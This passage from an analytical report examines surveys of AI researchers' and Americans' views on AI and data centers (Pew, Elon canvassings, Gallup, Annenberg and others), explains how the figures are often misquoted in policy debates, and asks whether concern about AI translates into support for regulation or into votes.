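A larger survey gives some support to Pew's picture. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people around the world who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. In that survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The comparable figure for Pew's experts is 79%, if "equally positive and negative" answers are added to the positive ones. The questions differ, and only a quarter of the researchers who gave a country worked in the US, so the two figures could be expected to match only roughly at best.

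The researchers were also more positive about AI than the public, as Pew's experts were. Fewer than 1% of them said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in an official survey. Yet researchers and the public picked the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public. Experts who call AI good for the country may well worry about it too.

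Self-selection could have biased both surveys, which makes their agreement less reassuring. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6% and assume that some self-selection took place. Their respondents were 81% men and mostly worked in universities or research organisations. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys about AI, both surveys will be too optimistic.

O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in March 2026 but closed it in July 2024, before Pew had invited its first expert. Neither survey can show what researchers think after seeing the models of 2025 and 2026. Answers about AI "today" are the most likely to be out of date. For example, 41% of Pew's experts thought AI would make medical diagnoses better than people whose job that is.

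*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a newer survey, from 2025, with much gloomier results. About half of the AI practitioners surveyed expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative, against 15% of Pew's experts. This is probably because the survey attracted pessimists, among both practitioners and the public, rather than because experts changed their minds within a year. Loakman and Lin heard from only 76 practitioners, most of them in Europe, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. Their sample of the public, recruited partly on Reddit, was also far more negative than Pew's (77% against 35%), and Pew's own surveys of the public showed no shift nearly that large.

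### The canvassings with Elon University

Long before the 2024 survey, Pew Research Center collected expert opinion by another method, which it called canvassing. It did this with the Imagining the Internet Center at Elon University in North Carolina. Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's research on the internet and technology, led the work with Janna Anderson of Elon. (Monica Anderson, who worked on the 2025 report, is a different person.)

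For each canvassing, the two centres emailed technologists, executives, scholars and activists they had picked for their interest in the future of the internet. Each person had to choose between two predictions and explain the choice in writing. The written answers fill most of the resulting reports, often with the respondents' names.

In *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Aaron Smith and Janna Anderson asked 1,896 respondents whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes while 52% said no. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018) reported that 63% of 979 respondents thought advancing AI would leave most people better off in 2030 than they were in 2018, while 37% thought it would not. The 602 respondents to a 2021 canvassing on ethics were more pessimistic, with 68% doubting that most AI systems would follow ethical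 principles focused on the public good by 2030 and 32% expecting that they would.

Unlike poll results, these percentages don't represent any larger group, because the canvassing's organisers used their own judgement to choose whom to invite. A different set of invitations could have turned 52 to 48 into 48 to 52. The 2024 expert survey has its own problems, but it at least selected people by a fixed rule (authors and presenters at 21 named conferences) that anyone can dispute or repeat.

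The forced choice in 2018 also makes the results harder to compare with those from 2024. The 63% from 2018 and the 56% from 2024 don't show that experts lost faith in AI, because the 2024 experts could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 29% did. If they had been forced to choose, anywhere from 56% to 85% might have been positive. A canvassing is more useful for its arguments than for its percentages. A reader can learn why an economist expects new jobs to replace old ones, and judge the reasoning regardless of how many others agreed.

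Rainie left Pew in 2023 for Elon, where he became director of the centre, now called Imagining the Digital Future. He and Janna Anderson have continued the canvassings there and compared them with surveys of the public. The centre's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, which looks ahead to 2040, describes its canvassing of experts as "non-scientific" and its survey of adults as nationally representative. Both the experts and the public named privacy as the area where AI would do the most harm, with 66% of the public expecting harm there.

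In July 2025 the centre surveyed 1,005 US adults about how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. Stanford HAI compares the results with experts' answers. Among adults, 51% expected AI to damage social and emotional intelligence, compared with 34% of experts, and 48% expected it to damage decision-making, compared with 30%. Similar shares of adults (55%) and experts (53%) expected it to damage mental well-being. The public's figures have an ordinary margin of error, but the experts' come from a canvassing, so the differences of 17 and 18 points show only roughly how far apart the two groups are.

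## How the figures are used in policy debates

People who quote Pew's figures in AI policy debates often use them to support claims Pew didn't ask about, for example that the public supports a certain law or that people would stop worrying if they knew more. One of the liveliest debates is over data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Pew began asking about them in January 2026, when the debate was already under way.

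### Pew's data center surveys

The United States had more than 3,000 working data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). President Trump strongly supports building them, but the politics don't follow party lines. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, imposed a statewide moratorium in August.

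The table combines results from two Pew surveys. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the January survey of 8,512 adults, and *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the survey of 10,548 adults conducted between 20 July and 9 August.

| Share of all US adults who say data centers are mostly bad for... | January | August | Not sure (January) |
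|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 21% |
| People's quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 27% |

In January, 25% of adults had heard nothing about data centers, so Pew did not ask them about their effects. They and the people who weren't sure made up the 52% of adults with no view on tax revenue. By August, only 12% had not heard of data centers, but roughly 45% either weren't sure about the effect on tax revenue or thought it was neither good nor bad. In January, more people expected data centers to help local jobs than to hurt them (25% against 15%), but by August the two groups were about equal.

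The January results are easy to misquote. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026), the topline, gives 53% rather than 39% for the environment because it includes only people who had heard of data centers. Comparing that 53% with August's 54% makes it look as if opinion barely changed, but the share rose 15 points, from 39% to 54%.

Some of the increase came from data centers becoming better known. If Pew again asked only people who had heard of them, about 61% of that group (54 ÷ 0.88) thought in August that they were bad for the environment, up from 53%. Had the group's opinion stayed at 53%, wider awareness alone would have lifted the figure for all adults to about 47% (0.88 × 53). So awareness accounts for roughly half of the 15 points. For quality of life it accounts for only about 5 of the 19, and the rest is a real worsening of opinion. (This treats people who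 first heard of data centers after January as if they thought like everyone else who knew of them.)

In Pew's later survey, 60% of people said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. The share was 68% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Opinion has also shifted in rural areas, where developers plan to build most of the new data centers. Half of rural residents now think data centers are bad for the environment, up from 32% in January.

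### How others quote Pew

ConstructConnect's *Data Center Survey* (2026), written for construction firms, reports that Americans worry about data centers but "recognize their positive effects on jobs and tax revenue". It suggests that builders use such findings to reduce opposition to their projects. However, only 25% of adults in the Pew survey thought data centers were good for jobs, and 23% for tax revenue. "Recognize" also implies that the benefits are real, which an opinion survey can't establish.

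Particle.news' *Pew Survey Shows Rising Public Opposition to Data Centers* links Pew's January results to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national moratorium. The article gives the correct sample size and percentages, but Pew had never asked about data centers before, so the survey could not show a rise. The published questions also covered the effects of data centers, not whether to stop building them. The headline may come from another finding, that people who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative than people who had heard a little (67% against 42% on energy costs). That finding compares two groups at a single time. News coverage may have turned people against data centers, or people already fighting one may have followed the news more closely.

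Stanford HAI uses Pew's figures more carefully in its research report for 2026, with the correct dates and sample sizes and a fair definition of the experts. But its summary is misleading on employment, where it gives the gap between experts and the public "on jobs alone" as 50 points, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public positive. Those figures come from a question about how people do their jobs. Most readers will take the phrase to mean whether there will be fewer jobs, and on that question the gap was 25 points.

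Some retellings of that report added errors. *Stanford report highlights growing disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else*, daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch story, contrasts the 56% of experts who expect AI to affect the country positively with the 10% of Americans who are more excited than concerned. The two figures come from different questions asked in different years. When the public was asked the same question as the experts, 17% expected a positive effect.

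The 10% figure is also misleading by itself, because another 38% of Americans in that survey were equally concerned and excited. Leaving out the "equally" answer is probably the easiest mistake to make with this question, because readers naturally assume that everyone who isn't excited is worried. SSRS (2026) gives all three answers for the June 2026 survey.

The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* describes a gulf between "those building AI and those living with it". The phrase "those building AI" doesn't fit the experts Pew surveyed, most of whom worked at universities rather than companies. Pew doesn't claim that they represent all AI experts.

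Old figures can also be mistaken for new ones. In May 2026, prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduced a Pew article that began with "Today" and described a survey "conducted in June", which meant June 2025. No newer result existed yet, so the percentages were fine to quote, but readers could not tell from the post that they were 11 months old.

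### Does concern mean support for a law?

A legislator might argue that the public supports their bill because 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. The best defence of this argument is that people who worry about a product usually want someone to control it, and surveys that ask about regulation find that large majorities want more of it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of the 2,980 people in an October survey by the University of Southern California said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

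But given that result, the legislator would do better to cite the question about regulation than the concern figure. If 76% of adults want more regulation and 52% are mainly concerned, at least 24% want more regulation without being mainly concerned. The 24% is approximate because the two figures come from different surveys. People can reasonably want rules for a technology they like, as most do for cars and medicines.

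Even that question is weak evidence of support for a particular bill. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) shows how much a headline figure depends on which answers are added together. ARI, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, hired Morning Consult to poll 2,202 registered voters in July. Its headline is that 71% say data centers need stronger rules or limits on construction. That total combines the 42% who said data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules with the 29% who wanted communities to limit construction. A developer could just as accurately add the 42% to the 14% who wanted communities to support construction, and announce that 56% see benefits in data centers. Only the 29% is much use in arguing for a moratorium, and even those voters were asked about limits set by communities, not a national ban.

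Public support also depends on what a law requires. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that voters were hesitant about data centers in their communities but receptive to ones powered by clean energy. The firm's client was Climate Power, a clean-energy group with an interest in that result. A ban on new data centers and a rule about how to power them could therefore get quite different levels of support from the same voters.

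Opponents of broad restrictions can also point out that worried people still want AI's potential benefits. Stanford HAI cites an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which 59% of respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous, so at least 11% must have said both. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro argues that construction moratoriums, pauses in development and wide-ranging regulation would together limit AI's economic benefits. He wants Congress to combine safeguards with faster adoption in areas such as health care. Polls can't settle his argument because it concerns the consequences of policies.

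### What explains the gap between experts and the public?

Experts may be more optimistic because they know more about AI. They follow what it can do, while many other people have tried a chatbot once or not at all, so it would be odd to give both groups equal weight on questions about capability. If the public underestimates what AI can do, it may also underestimate the good it can do in medicine or science.

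The rival explanation is that experts have a stake in AI, since their salaries and reputations depend on it. Pew's results support this only partly. Experts at companies were just 8 points more likely than those at universities to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain much. People who choose careers in AI, whether at companies or universities, may already have been optimistic about it.

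Neither explanation has to be entirely right, because experts and the public may be weighing different things. An expert who predicts large productivity gains does not contradict a cashier who expects someone else to collect them. The expert knows how a model works but has no special authority on how employers will share the profits.

The claim that the public is misinformed also gives opponents of regulation limited support. Even if better information led the public to adopt the experts' views, the public would still want more regulation, since similar majorities of both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much. People with more experience of AI don't reject regulation either. In the USC survey, 73% of daily AI users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who didn't use AI. Gramlich and colleagues found that in Pew's January survey, the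 people who had heard the most about data centers were the most critical of them. These people weren't necessarily well informed, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that opposition comes from unfamiliarity.

### Does distrust of government mean people want less regulation?

In February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Opponents of new rules can use this figure to make a serious argument that giving more power to an institution most people expect to fail could produce bad rules that are hard to repeal, and that the public would have little reason to believe the rules protected it.

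The alternative reading is that people want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so properly. In the USC survey, 76% said the government was doing too little about AI, and 59% did not trust the national government on the development of data centers. These add up to 135%, so at least 35% of respondents held both views. Respondents trusted big technology companies less than the government, with 71% saying they did not trust them at all on data centers. People who distrust both may still prefer government regulation to none.

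Differences between the parties also suggest that people who distrust the government's regulation of AI want better regulation rather than less. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in that regulation, and in the USC survey Democrats were also more likely to say the government was doing too little (86% against 68%). If distrust made people want less regulation, one would expect Democrats to be less likely to say this. The comparison is between parties, not individuals, and Democrats have an obvious reason to distrust a Republican administration. The evidence also leaves open who should do the regulating, since someone who distrusts Washington might prefer a state or an independent agency.

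Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that experts share the public's distrust of both government and companies, and asked, "Who's supposed to do it then?"

### How Pew compares with other pollsters

Pew's figures on AI's long-term effects closely match those from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In February 2026, Pew asked its randomly recruited panel what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and 16% said positive and 40% negative. That spring, a nationally representative survey for Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked about the impact on the United States over the next decade, and 17% said positive and 42% negative. The results are nearly the same despite the different wording and time spans, which suggests that most people are giving a general impression of AI rather than a forecast for a particular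 year. The agreement also makes it less likely that either organisation had a bad sample, but they could still share an error, since people who refuse all surveys are missing from both.

Polls on local data centers differ far more. The Gallup results come from Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The others come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) and *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that generally favours technological development.

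| Pollster | When (2026) | What it asked about | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | Building AI data centers in the area | 71% oppose | 27% favour |
| Annenberg | Ending in March | Building new data centers in the area | 49% oppose | – |
| Annenberg | June–July | The same | 61% oppose | – |
| Pew | July–August | A new data center operating in the area | 60% uncomfortable | – |
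| ITIF | Published August | New data centers in the community | 46% oppose | 26% support |

Gallup and Pew both draw random samples. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults, according to thevergetoday's *AI data centers Gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026), a copy of a Verge article. Chance could explain only a small part of the 11-point gap between 71% and 60%, and the wording probably explains more. Being uncomfortable with a building is not the same as opposing it, and Gallup called the buildings "AI data centers", which could put off people who dislike AI. In January, Pew told respondents that data centers also power streaming and online banking. In July, YouGov (2026) described them as facilities for "storing and transmitting data", without mentioning AI.

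Gallup's and ITIF's results on data centers differ mostly because more of Gallup's respondents took a side. In Gallup's poll, 2% gave neither answer, compared with 28% in ITIF's. Among people who did take a side, opposition was 72% in Gallup's poll (71 ÷ 98) and 64% in ITIF's (46 ÷ 72), which shrinks the gap from 25 points to 8. A campaigner can find a reputable poll to support either "seven in ten oppose" or "fewer than half oppose". Changes measured by one pollster asking the same question each time are safer to quote, and Annenberg and Pew both found that opinion of data centers worsened during 2026.

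### Does AI change how people vote?

Some people argue that politicians can safely ignore Pew's figures on concern about AI because AI ranks low among voters' priorities. Pew's question doesn't test this, since people can answer it without comparing AI with health care, crime or any other issue. To test it, a pollster would have to ask people to rank the issues, or to name the most important one without seeing a list.

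The argument has some indirect support. Even after months of protests, only 35% of adults in Pew's summer survey had heard a lot about data centers. Majorities of both parties also want more regulation of AI, so voters have little reason to switch parties over the issue unless the candidates disagree.

The midterm elections of November 2026 provide the strongest evidence that voters care about at least some issues connected with AI. Hatfield reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers. Politicians had already begun to respond, including Abbott, whose moratorium went against the position of a president from his own party.

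A ballot measure is a favourable test, however, because voters decide a single issue, usually one already debated locally, without giving up anything else they want from a candidate. The votes were also about buildings that use a lot of power and water. In Gallup's polling, half of opponents named the use of these resources as their top concern, and negative views of AI were among the less common reasons.

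Opinion of data centers has also moved separately from opinion of AI. Between its two surveys, Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers but no real change in the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (65%, then 68%). In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, while views of data centers became much more negative within seven months. People may be starting to connect the two subjects, since an AP-NORC poll in September, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the past year. For now, the ballot results are much better evidence that voters will act on electricity bills and land use than that they will choose a candidate for Congress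 because of AI.
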